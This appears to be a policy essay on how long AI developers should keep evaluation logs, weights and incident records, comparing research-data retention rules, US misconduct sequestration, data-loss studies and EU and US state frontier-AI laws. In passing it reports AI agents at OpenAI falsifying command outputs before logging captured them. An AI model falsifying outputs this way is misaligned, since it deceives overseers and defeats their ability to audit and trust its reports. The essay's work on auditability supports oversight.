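Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March 2027, releases it with a safety report in June 2027, and withdraws it in June 2029. Outsiders sometimes ask to see the evaluation logs, and the last request arrives in May 2034.

Some research retention periods depend on events that have no exact equivalent for an AI model, so the table uses the closest match. The end of training counts as the end of both the study and its funding. June 2027 counts as the date when the company closes the project's accounts and finishes testing, which is the closest equivalent to a trial. Withdrawal corresponds only loosely to the product's expiry. The table also assumes that the company kept the logs until May 2034, granted the request, and let the requester use them that month.

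| Rule | Clock | Counted from | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHRC, 3 years | End of project funding | March 2027 | March 2030 |
| US federal grants, 3 years | Final financial report | June 2027 | June 2030 |
| NHMRC, 5 years | Publication | June 2027 | June 2032 |
| MRC, basic research, 10 years | Completion of the study | March 2027 | March 2037 |
| DFG, 10 years | Results become public | June 2027 | June 2037 |
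| EPSRC, 10 years | Last access request | May 2034 | May 2044 |
| UKRI draft, 10 years | Last known reuse | May 2034 | May 2044 |
| MRC, clinical studies, 20 years | Completion of the study | March 2027 | March 2047 |
| MHRA, drug trials, 25 years | End of the trial | June 2027 | June 2052 |
| MHRA, advanced therapies, 30 years | Expiry of the product | June 2029 | June 2059 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than 29 years apart. Under the three shortest rules, the company could have deleted the logs at least 23 months before the last request arrived. All ten rules would have prevented the 2028 deletion of the logs behind the 97 percent refusal rate.

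Much of the difference between expiry dates comes from the number of years each rule sets, but the event that starts the count also matters. Four of the rules set ten years, yet their expiry dates run from March 2037 to May 2044. Counting from the last request instead of from release moves the expiry date by six years and eleven months, while doubling a period from five years to ten moves it by only five years. A five-year rule can therefore outlast a ten-year one. If a company had to keep its logs for five years after withdrawal, and each request restarted the count, the May 2034 request would arrive a month before the logs expired and extend the period to May 2039. A ten-year period counted from publication would end in June 2037.

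This result depends on the model staying in use for a long time. If the company had withdrawn it after six months and nobody had asked for the logs, the possible starting dates for the retention period would all fall within a year of one another. The date when the company could delete the logs would then depend almost entirely on the number of years required.

A company could also change some of the dates by how it interprets the rules. The MRC counts from the completion of the study, but a developer keeps learning from a model while customers use it. If the study lasts until the model is withdrawn, the ten-year period for basic research ends in June 2039 instead of March 2037. EPSRC counts from the end of privileged access to the data, which is also ambiguous. A university researcher's privileged access normally ends within a few years, but a company that never shares its logs keeps its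 privileged access indefinitely. Under a literal reading, the retention period would never start, so the company could never delete the logs. The company could equally argue that it has no duty to keep them until the period starts.

### Choosing a clock for a model that keeps changing

The data behind a scientific paper are usually fixed by the time it appears. An AI developer, however, may keep training a model after release and publish new versions under the same name. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. Developers also distil models, training a new, often smaller model on the answers of an existing one. Each of these practices makes at least one of the retention periods hard to apply.

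Engineers can find the date training ended in their own records. But a model that is updated every few months has no obvious end of training, so the company would choose the date. The retention period could also expire while the model was still in use. A model that finished training in March 2027 could still be answering customers in 2038, a year after the company had lawfully deleted the evidence that it was safe.

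Outsiders can check a retention period that starts at publication, because they know when the model and its safety report came out. Its main weakness is that it never starts for a model the company keeps internal, as the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was. The University of Adelaide partly solves this problem for unpublished research by counting five years from publication or from the conclusion or abandonment of the project. Updates are also a problem. If only the first release counts, the retention period for tests of a 2029 version would start in 2027, when the model first came out.

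EPSRC's rule keeps the records that people want and allows the rest to be deleted, which makes sense when storage is expensive. It would work badly for a company that would prefer not to be audited. Requests extend the retention period only if others have used the data, so a developer that refused everyone access could argue for deletion in June 2037, ten years after release, while one that gave auditors access would have to keep the logs until May 2044. A university has other reasons to share its data, but for a company the rule would penalise openness. If refused requests counted too, a competitor could prolong the duty indefinitely by sending one each year. People also don't request records of a problem they haven't heard of, so nobody outside Anthropic would have requested the transcript of the January incident.

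The retention period is best counted from a model's withdrawal, because the model can cause harm, and raise questions about its safety, for as long as people use it. Medicines law has a precedent in the MHRA's requirement that the owner of the data keep the trial documentation for as long as the product is authorised, and the final report for five years after that. For an AI model, withdrawal would have to mean that the developer has stopped all use of it, including internal use. Otherwise a company could announce a withdrawal and start the retention period while its own staff kept using the model. This definition also covers models that were never released. In the example, ten years from withdrawal would end in June 2039.

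There are good objections to this. A company can't know at release how long it will have to store the records, which makes the cost hard to budget. Owners of medicines accept the same uncertainty, but a regulator records when a medicine's authorisation ends. A developer would usually announce a model's withdrawal itself, so an auditor would need the company's deployment records to confirm the date. Frequent updates would also create many overlapping retention periods. Each version's logs can follow that version's period, but versions built on the same training corpus share its records, and the company would have to keep those until the last of the versions' periods ended.

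Published copies of a model's weights are a more serious difficulty, because the developer can't recall them and won't know when the last user stops. If withdrawal meant the end of all use anywhere, the records could never expire. The practical choice is to count the retention period from the last day the developer itself used or distributed the weights. That date may be too early for a model that spreads widely afterwards, so reviews of the kind the MRC suggests would be needed to extend the period while the model remains popular.

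An old model's records may need to last as long as the models distilled from it. Suppose the developer trains a smaller model on the 2027 model's answers and sells the smaller model until 2033. If the smaller model misbehaves, the cause may lie in the older model's training, but the retention period for the older model's records began in 2029. A rule could require the developer to keep the records of every ancestor of a model still in use. But developers routinely use older models to build new ones, so few records would ever expire under that rule.

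A narrower rule would restart the retention period when a developer relies on old records for a new public claim. Some research rules already work this way. Under the *Archiving FAQ* of CRC 1252, a DFG-funded research centre, the ten years run from the publication of any study that relies on the data, however old the data are. The MHRA also extends its 25-year period if a trial's data are supporting an application to market a medicine when it ends, and the sponsor must then keep the records for at least two years after the medicine is approved. In the example, if a safety report for the smaller model cited the 2027 tests in January 2031, the developer would have to keep those logs until January 2041.

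A developer could avoid restarting the retention period by not citing its old tests. It would then have to run new tests to support its claim and keep those logs, so an auditor would lose little. It is harder to deal with a report that relies on earlier work without specifying which records it used. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, drew partly on experience with earlier models, and an auditor can't tell from a phrase like that which logs should be kept. To avoid this problem, each safety report would have to list the records behind its claims.

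A retention rule can combine two periods that start from different events and require records to be kept until both have ended. Griffith University's *Research Data Retention Guide* (2024) does this for clinical research on adults, where staff must keep the data for at least 15 years after the trial and at least ten years after the last service to the patient or the last medico-legal action. For an AI model, one period would start when the developer itself stopped using or distributing the model, and the other when it last relied publicly on the records. An outside request would not restart either period, but the developer would have to keep the relevant logs until it had answered the request and any dispute over a refusal had ended.

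## Who holds research records, and are they there when someone asks?

A record can disappear long before its retention period ends if no specific person is looking after it. In funded science, the custodian is usually a university, but its researchers handle the files every day. Outsiders who ask for old data usually don't get it. They get it much more often where researchers had to hand the data over before publishing.

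### From the laboratory to the repository

The university usually owns the data because it signs the grant and employs the scientists, but a grant or contract can assign ownership differently. The University of Oxford's *Research Data Management Policy* leaves ownership to those agreements and requires the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, to understand and follow their terms. The principal investigator also has day-to-day responsibility for the data, including data produced by the rest of the group.

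The MRC framework adds a register and a named person, who can be the principal investigator, a librarian or a data manager. At a minimum, the register must list where the data are, when researchers collected them, what type they are, and any decision to destroy them. An entry about destruction serves as a deletion record, a short note that remains after the data are gone and ideally includes the reason. An auditor who finds a file missing can then tell whether someone destroyed it deliberately or lost it.

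Under the MRC's framework, the project's leader keeps the data at first. The data may later move to a central store or a repository, an archive that keeps datasets for the long term and describes them so others can find them. Each organisation should have a policy on when data move. Oxford expects researchers to deposit the data behind their publications in a repository. If the repository is outside the university, they should also create an entry in Oxford's archive that describes the data and points to them, so the university has a record of data it doesn't hold.

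Researchers who leave Oxford have to tell their head of department where their data will be and who will have access. The department may keep a copy but doesn't have to. If a researcher leaves without telling anyone, the university may not notice until someone asks for the data.

### What happens after an allegation of misconduct

Leaving data with the person who produced them is a problem when that person may have made them up. In the United States, a federal regulation (Title 42, Part 93) then requires the university to take the records away if the research was supported by the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes NIH. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the regulation in 2024. Universities must follow the new text for allegations they receive from 1 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2024). For older allegations they use the 2005 text, unless they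 and the accused both choose the new one in writing.

Under the eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions*, a university official assesses whether an allegation describes research misconduct, concerns work that the regulation covers, and is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. If so, the university must open an inquiry and promptly sequester the records, which means taking them into its own custody so that the accused can't alter them. Whenever possible, it must do this before or when it tells the accused about the allegation. It must also collect any other relevant items that come to light later. Where appropriate, it gives the accused copies or supervised access.

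In December 2025 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the federal office that oversees these cases, published *Guidance on Research Records*, its non-binding advice on what to collect. The list includes laboratory notebooks, graphing files, the source files of specialised software and forensic copies of hard drives. ORI wants raw data files with their metadata, not just screenshots, because a mismatch between a source file and the published figure may indicate falsification. Ideally, a reviewer could trace a disputed figure back to the original data. The university also has to document who is responsible for the records and where they are, from the moment it takes them.

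A university can't easily remove a microscope that several laboratories share, so it may copy the data instead, provided the copy is substantially equivalent as evidence. In ORI's view, that means keeping the same file structure and metadata.

The university must also inventory the records it sequesters. If the inquiry leads to a full investigation, the university has 30 days to send ORI its report, with a list of the sequestered records and a description of how it collected them. The inventory in the final investigation report may omit records the investigators did not consider, but the university must still keep them. Some commenters on the draft regulation objected to the burden of sequestering irrelevant material. According to the Federal Register, ORI kept the requirement because it had found that records an institution originally set aside could turn out to matter. METR had the same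 experience at OpenAI, where the first selection of transcripts contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

The university must keep the whole case file, including the unused records, for seven years after its own proceeding or any related HHS proceeding ends, whichever is later. HHS can ask for copies at any point, or take custody itself.

### When missing records count as evidence

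To find misconduct, a university has to show that misconduct more likely than not occurred. Under the eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, missing records count as evidence of misconduct in only two situations. The first is when the university shows that the accused intentionally or knowingly destroyed the records after learning of the allegation. The second is when the accused claims to have the records but refuses a request to hand them over.

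The 2005 text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Evidentiary standards*, also covered a researcher who "had the opportunity to maintain the records but did not do so", if the failure was at least reckless and departed significantly from accepted practice in the field. The old regulation also gave institutions a "continuing obligation" to maintain adequate records for misconduct proceedings, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for maintenance and custody of research records and evidence* (2010). The corresponding section now begins with sequestration.

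Under the current text, if a researcher threw away raw data a week before a complaint arrived, that is not evidence of misconduct. The same would be true of the developer that deleted its refusal logs in 2028, two years before the accident. This protects individuals, who often lose data innocently and whose careers are at stake. The case for protecting a company's safety claims in the same way is much weaker.

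The regulation is also limited to misconduct within six years of the allegation, unless the accused has since reused or cited the disputed work for their own potential benefit, or the misconduct could seriously affect public health or safety. Both exceptions would suit AI records, since developers build on old test results and a model may cause harm long after its release.

### How data disappear

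*The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (Vines, Albert and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known measurement of data loss. In April 2013 the researchers requested the data from 516 papers published between 1991 and 2011 by emailing their authors. All the papers applied the same statistical method to measurements of plants or animals, so differences between kinds of data were less likely to distort the comparison. After about seven weeks the researchers had 101 datasets. For another 20 papers, the authors said the data existed but would not share them, and for 37, the authors said the data were lost or on storage media they could no longer read.

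Among those 158 papers, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17 percent for each year of a paper's age. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so they fall at a different rate from the percentage of datasets that survive. If 90 percent of datasets existed at the start, the odds would be 9 to 1. After ten years at this rate, the odds would be about 1.4 to 1, meaning 58 percent of the datasets still existed.

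Old papers' authors were harder to reach because more of their email addresses had stopped working. But authors with a working address were just as likely to reply about an old paper as about a recent one, so growing reluctance to answer does not explain the decline. Some said that their computer had been stolen, others that the data might be in a box in their parents' attic or was on a Zip disk they had no drive to read.

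The estimate depends on the minority of authors who said what had happened to their data. If embarrassment made authors who had lost data less likely to reply, the true losses were higher. But authors could have recovered some of the data on old disks with a few hours' work, and Vines and colleagues thought more might have made the effort for an important medical project.

Authors also retire and die. *Data retrieval and harmonisation for individual participant data meta-analysis* reports on a project that gathered patient data on a neglected tropical disease but could not obtain the data from 116 studies. For 42 of these, the authors had retired, and for 30, the data were old and lost. For five, the authors were willing to help but couldn't get clearance from their institutions because it was unclear who owned the data. A *Correction* to a paper on DDX3, a human protein involved in HIV replication,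 reports that the original images for several figures are unavailable and that the corresponding author is dead.

An AI company could lose evaluation logs when it closes a departed employee's cloud account, or keep a checkpoint that nobody can load because the software around it has changed. Staff also move between AI companies, so a rule that relied on the researcher who ran a test to keep its records would put them at risk when that researcher left.

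### Promises to share data on request

Many journals require authors to state whether readers can obtain their data, and authors often answer that the data are available on request. In 2022, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested these offers in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They examined 3,556 articles published in January 2019 by BioMed Central's open-access journals, and requested the data for the 1,792 whose statements offered to share it. Only 122 authors provided the data, and the other 93 percent declined or did not reply. Authors who had offered to share did so no more often than authors who had made no such statement.

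Other studies have had more success, but seldom much more. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, a review of a method for scoring work by comparing it in pairs, needed the data from 102 papers. For 44 of them, the authors replied that they could not provide the data, and most said it no longer existed. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) had the highest success rate, at about half. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) searched online and asked authors for the data behind 600 papers.

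| Study | Data sought | Papers or datasets | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vines and colleagues | Plant and animal measurements, 1991 to 2011 | 516 | 101 (20%) |
| Gabelica and colleagues | Data that authors had offered to share, January 2019 | 1,792 | 122 (7%) |
| *Comparative judgement as a research tool* | Scores from paired comparisons | 102 | 33 (32%) |
| *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* | Education data listed as available on request | 35 | 18 (51%) |
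| Miske and colleagues | Social and behavioural science, 2009 to 2018 | 600 | 144 (24%) |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the fields and the ways of asking differ. They also measure whether an outsider could get the data, which is a stricter test than whether the data still existed, since an author who ignores an email may have kept everything. An auditor without the power to compel an answer would still not get that data.

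Some studies did not require authors to send their data. In *Data sharing statements*, Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025) emailed medical authors whose papers had offered data on request, and asked only whether they could share the data and when. They reported that just 31 percent provided access, and even that figure measures willingness to share.

Keeping the data without the code also limits what a checker can do. When Miske and colleagues had both the data and the code, they reproduced the published results exactly for 75 percent of the papers. When they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources and write new code, they did so for 11 percent. Researchers who share their code may be more careful, which could account for part of the gap. Still, an auditor who had a benchmark's questions but not the developer's grader or scaffold would have to do similar reconstruction.

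### Depositing data before publication

More data is available when journals require authors to deposit it in advance. In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013) looked online for the data behind 229 recent papers that used the same genetics program, published in 12 journals. At journals that only recommended archiving, 10 of 89 papers had their data online, a share not significantly higher than at journals with no policy.

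Requiring authors to archive their data raised the odds of finding them 17-fold compared with having no policy (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 79.6). At journals that also required each paper to state where the data were, the odds were 974 times higher (interval about 98 to 9,699). Only two journals had such a rule and the interval is wide, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the effect was clearly large.

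A tendency for more careful authors to choose stricter journals can't be the whole explanation, because in 2010, the year before the requirement began, none of the 27 eligible papers in three of the four strict journals had archived their data.

The BioMed Central journals that Gabelica and colleagues studied also required a statement, yet almost nobody received the data. Authors could comply by promising to share it later. The two strictest journals instead required authors to deposit the data and say where, which an editor could check before accepting the paper.

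A frontier developer that writes in a system card that its logs are "available to auditors on request" makes the weaker kind of statement. A stronger rule would require the company to archive the records behind each claim, and list their locations, before publishing the card. The company would then collect the records while the people who ran the tests still knew where everything was.

### The Cornell pizza papers

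*Statistical heartburn* describes an attempt to check four articles about pizza diners from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, known for its popular research on eating habits. The critics had noticed numbers that seemed inconsistent, so they asked each article's corresponding author for the data. They received one reply, from the lab's communications specialist, who suggested that they replicate the study. They wrote back that they wanted to check the apparent inconsistencies, and two weeks later had heard nothing more. The publisher of at least one of the articles required authors to make their raw data freely available.

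The critics could still find some errors in the published statistics. For example, if ten people answer a question in whole numbers, their average can't be 3.45. But such checks can't show what the right number is or whether the mistake was honest.

In 2018 Cornell found that Brian Wansink, who directed a research lab there, had committed academic misconduct, including failing to document and preserve his results properly. The same year, the JAMA group of journals retracted six of his papers after Cornell told them it did not have the original data and so could not assure them the results were valid. The university was responsible for the research but had left the only copies of the data with the lab.

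Outsiders could check a system card for impossible percentages in the same way, but they would need the model's replies to check the grading.

### Do data management plans help?

Funders try to prevent such losses by asking for a data management plan, in which researchers state what data they will produce, keep and share. The University of Dundee's *UKRI consultation on a new research data policy* reports a 2025 survey of the university's researchers, in which half wrote a plan for every new project, a third updated it during the project, and fewer than one in five used it to allocate resources to data management. The university does not say how many people answered, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that many plans have little effect on the work.

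*A shifting landscape of data management plans* (Salmon, 2026) reports the findings of an independent review that UKRI commissioned from the consultancy Research Consulting, which interviewed 71 people from funders, universities, publishers and other organisations. The review found little evaluation, in Britain or elsewhere, of whether the plans change researchers' behaviour or increase use of the data. Participants doubted that anyone had ever lost a grant because of a weak plan. Peer reviewers often felt unqualified to judge the technical parts, and applicants hesitated to show the full cost of data management in case it made their bids less competitive. The review concludes that the system has turned good practice into "an administrative exercise".

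Two of UKRI's councils follow up on plans during projects and use their own data centres to monitor compliance, but the review found that the other councils could not afford to do this at the time. In April 2026, UKRI (2026) was still working out how to monitor its new data policy. Monitoring is also a problem at journals. David Moher, one of three researchers who reviewed journals' data sharing rules, told Times Higher Education (*Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told*, 2026) that journals publish very little about how they monitor or enforce these rules.

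A regulator could check an AI developer's record keeping by asking, without warning, for the complete log of one evaluation from two years earlier. The regulator would learn more from this than from a retention plan alone, which would probably be well written whether or not the company had kept the log. The check would cost little, and a company that failed it would find the fault in its archive before an accident made the missing log important.

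### Who should hold an AI developer's records?

The US misconduct rule depends on the institution that takes the records being separate from the accused. That separation is imperfect because a university has its own reputation to protect, but the official who collects the hard drives did not run the experiment, and HHS can take custody. A frontier developer under investigation would be the accused as well as the owner and holder of the records. Unless that arrangement changed, an auditor would have to trust the company to preserve evidence against itself.

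The least disruptive change would be to appoint an internal archivist outside the research and product teams. This would keep the company's secrets in-house. Test systems would automatically send every log to the archive, so researchers could not choose which runs to submit. The archivist would maintain a register like the MRC's, and only the archivist could approve deletions.

The main objection is that the company pays the archivist and can overrule or dismiss them. Companies already face this difficulty with internal auditors, who check whether management's controls work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that these auditors report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they examine. They also find that in-house teams reduce the risk of leaks, while fully outsourced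 teams raise fewer doubts about independence, and that a mixed team under an internal head of audit can have some of both advantages.

An archivist could also report to the board and be dismissed only with its consent. Internal auditors could check that the logging worked, and evaluators placed inside the company could test samples of the archive. These arrangements would protect the records from a manager who wanted to remove an embarrassing log, but not from a board that wanted it removed.

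An outside depositary would address that weakness, because the board could not alter what the depositary held. The objection is that this would increase the security risk. A model's weights are valuable to thieves and foreign governments, and every additional copy is another place to steal them from. Old logs may also describe how to get past a model's safeguards.

Each day, the developer could send the depositary the register and a digital fingerprint of every new file but keep the files, so the depositary would not need readable copies. The fingerprints would reveal any later change to a file. If someone deleted a file, the register would still list it, and the developer would have to explain its absence. For the few records that matter most, the depositary could hold encrypted copies while a different body held the key.

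Fingerprints have limits that a rule would have to allow for. They can't restore a deleted file, and they show only that a log hasn't changed since it was deposited. OpenAI's agents falsified command outputs before the logging system recorded them, so fingerprints of those transcripts would still have matched.

Depositaries can also close. Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, found that more than a fifth of European repositories were "dead", meaning they no longer worked at their known addresses. Some had moved without redirecting visitors, so their contents may have survived, but about 12,000 scholarly works referred to or used material that was no longer at the address given. Macgregor and Davidson also cite evidence that repositories sometimes depend on funding lasting only two to five years. A depositary for AI records would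 need a named successor and advance funding for the whole retention period. A register and a set of fingerprints take up so little space that two depositaries could easily each hold a copy.

A regulator's hold would apply sequestration to a company. After a serious incident, the company would have to stop deleting related records, list them and hand over copies when the regulator asked. The hold would not require a lawsuit, unlike a preservation order, in which a court tells a company to keep possible evidence.

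Such a hold could easily come too late. OpenAI had erased the agents' earlier messages before the week that METR investigated, and Anthropic learned of its January incident months afterwards. No regulator could have ordered either company to preserve its records before hearing about the incident.

A hold that starts automatically, as soon as the company has reason to suspect a serious incident, would reduce the delay. Under the US rule, a university similarly has to sequester records once it finds an allegation credible, without waiting for ORI to tell it to. If the company misses an incident, only the ordinary retention period requires it to keep the records.

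Engineers might also fear that a hold would prevent them from repairing a dangerous system. Under a provision like the one for shared laboratory instruments, a forensic copy made before the repair, with the file structure and metadata intact, could be held in place of the original machines. At first, the hold should cover every run from the period, not just those the company considers relevant.

These arrangements work best together. The archivist comes first, because neither a fingerprint nor a hold can recover a log that nobody kept. An auditor needs the outside register to tell whether the archivist was allowed to do the job. The hold then keeps the most important records for longer and gives a public authority a right to copies.

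A rule would also have to specify what happens when a required log is missing. If the logs behind a 97 percent refusal rate are gone before their retention period ends, the auditor can treat the figure as unverified without having to prove that anyone acted dishonestly. The company can then withdraw the figure or run the test again. This is fair to a company that lost its files by accident.

Marking a figure "unverified" when its logs are missing is too lenient if the logs would have shown that the figure was false, because the company does better than if it had kept them. If a company deliberately destroys records after an incident or an auditor's request, the rule should therefore let the auditor infer that the records were damaging. The rule should also revive the broader American wording from 2005 for companies, so that a reckless failure to keep required logs counts as evidence too.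 Otherwise a developer that expected bad results could protect itself by never setting up the archive.

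## What must frontier AI developers keep today, and who could require more?

The European Union and three American states already have record-keeping rules for frontier developers. Most cover documents, such as safety policies, model descriptions and audit reports, and hardly any cover the transcripts, training files and weights that an auditor would use to check the accuracy of those documents. A law that New York's governor signed in December 2025 came closer to covering such records, with a duty to keep information about safety tests, but an amendment removed that duty three months later.

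### Ten years of paperwork in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 53, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must describe how the company trained and tested the model, what the evaluations found, and where the training data came from. A company can describe its sources without keeping the data, or even a full manifest of it.

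Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets no retention period for documentation. Article 54 sets one only for companies outside the EU, which must appoint a representative inside it. The representative must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills this gap for companies that sign it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way, and the AI Office may send it more requests for information.

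The Code's Transparency chapter commits signatories to keep every version of a model's documentation until ten years after the model's release. For the most capable models, the Safety and Security chapter requires them to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least as long. They must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to compile this information until the AI Office asks for it, and by then the people who made the decisions may have left.

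The Code covers evaluation logs mainly by requiring samples. A company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more later. But the Code doesn't specify how long a company must keep the rest of the log, and a company that has deleted it can't supply more. Five samples would show an auditor what a typical exchange looked like, but they would very likely miss a problem that affected one run in a hundred.

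Kodama and Chen explain that a separate rule for serious incidents requires signatories to report the chain of events and the root cause, and to keep their documentation for at least five years. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that nobody could write such a report well without the agents' transcripts, so in practice a company would have to keep at least some of them while it investigated. But the rule only helps once the company knows about the incident.

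High-risk systems have stricter rules, which do not apply yet. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical and quality-management documents for ten years after it goes on the market. Article 19 requires them to keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, if they control those logs. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

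The six-month minimum is the only retention period for raw logs in any of these laws, and it covers logs from a system in use, not from the tests before its release. It is also shorter than the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find its January 2026 incident.

### Five years for redacted text in California

California's rule is narrower than the EU's. Most duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework, and a report on each new model that summarises their risk assessments. If a developer redacts part of a document, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not specify when the five years start.

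This duty covers only what the developer redacts. A developer that redacts a 97 percent refusal rate has to keep the figure, but one that reports it in full has no redacted text to keep, and the law does not require it to keep the logs behind the figure. Another California law requires generative AI developers to post documentation about their training data online, but this too is only a description of the data.

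The rules for incident reports have a similar gap. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. SB 53 does not stop the developer from deleting the transcripts after it files the report, although laws against destroying evidence might.

### What an Illinois auditor could ask for

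Illinois copied California's five-year rule for redacted text and added an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first mandatory third-party audit for large AI developers in the United States. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements, and assesses its internal controls.

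Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing, before release, whether each model can help with biological weapons. To confirm that the company did this, the auditor would need dated logs of the tests, the results, and a record of who approved the release after seeing those results. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it does not require the company to keep them until then. For a model released in June 2027, the first audit would come at least six months later.

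The Act also does not specify what the auditor should conclude if the logs are missing. The auditor must describe the information reviewed, and the company must publish the report with any redactions, so a careful auditor could make the gap public. Latham & Watkins advises companies to prepare by documenting internal controls such as board oversight, escalation procedures and periodic internal reviews, but a company could follow all of this advice and still have no test logs.

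The company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. The wording doesn't specify which model, and the audit covers the whole company. If any of its frontier models counts, a company that always has one deployed must keep every report indefinitely.

The evidence behind the report is less likely to be kept. The company may forbid the auditor to copy, retain or remove material, to protect its secrets. The company may then hold the only copies, which it is free to delete. The Act exempts auditors' work papers from public records requests if a state agency obtains them, which suggests that legislators expected such papers to exist, but it does not require anyone to keep them.

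### How New York dropped its duty to keep test records

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started as a stricter bill. The original version would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but an early amendment removed that requirement. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 still included a duty that SB 53 does not.

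The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to record the specific tests behind their safety assessments, and the results, before deploying a frontier model. As far as reasonably possible, the records had to give "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep their safety protocols for nearly the same period.

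The five-year requirement was stronger than it looks because the definition of deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The five years would not have started until that use had stopped too.

This duty would have helped the auditor check the 97 percent refusal rate. The company would have had to keep the dangerous requests, the sampling settings and the rules for grading a reply that refused and then partly complied, so that someone else could repeat the test. But the auditor still might not have learned whether customers received the version the company tested.

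The wording also had weaknesses. Someone can repeat a procedure without the original transcripts, so a company could have argued that its scores were the "test results" and deleted the model's replies. The duty covered only tests used in a required assessment, which might have excluded failed or abandoned runs. It also did not require the company to keep the model checkpoint, without which nobody could have repeated the test.

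Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only after lawmakers accepted major changes. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and that legislators then negotiated the return of some provisions that went beyond SB 53. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026.

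The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed and replaced the entire original article. The new article omits the duties to keep test records and an unredacted copy of the safety protocol with the dates of every revision. The only retention duty left is California's five-year rule for redacted text. The new definition of deployment also excludes a company's own use of its models.

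The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, New York's duty to keep test records was in force for those eight days and applied only to models that companies deployed during them, so it never constrained developers in practice.

The main argument for the amendment is consistency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that closer alignment could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. This is a reasonable argument for shared definitions and reporting forms, since conflicting ones create work without adding safety. It is a weaker argument for removing the duty to keep test records, because California does not prohibit keeping them. A developer could have complied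 with both laws by keeping what New York required.

New York could still recover part of the retention duty it repealed. The new act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law. The legislature invited the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements but did not mention retention in that provision. If the office tried to restore the old duty directly, a developer could object that the legislature had just repealed it.

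The disclosure statement offers a safer route. Large frontier developers must file one with the office every two years to operate in New York, and it must contain all the information the office requires. The office could ask each company to list its evaluation logs, where they are and when it plans to delete them. The list would give auditors the kind of register that the MRC expects of universities, though it would not oblige a company to keep any log. A company that gave false information would face a penalty of $1,000 a day until it corrected the entry. Illinois requires a similar filing, which companies must renew every year.

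### Promises to keep model weights

None of these laws requires a developer to keep a model's weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep the transcripts. Its reasons included the value of old models to researchers and the possibility that models have interests of their own that matter morally, but auditing was not the purpose.

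The commitment is still useful to an auditor because it has the longest retention period of any rule discussed here and covers internal models, which most of the legal duties leave out. However, an auditor would also need the system prompt, safeguards and software that ran with the weights to test what customers used. The commitment also lasts only as long as the company. If Anthropic went bankrupt or another company bought it, no one would be bound to keep the weights, even though auditors might have more questions than usual.

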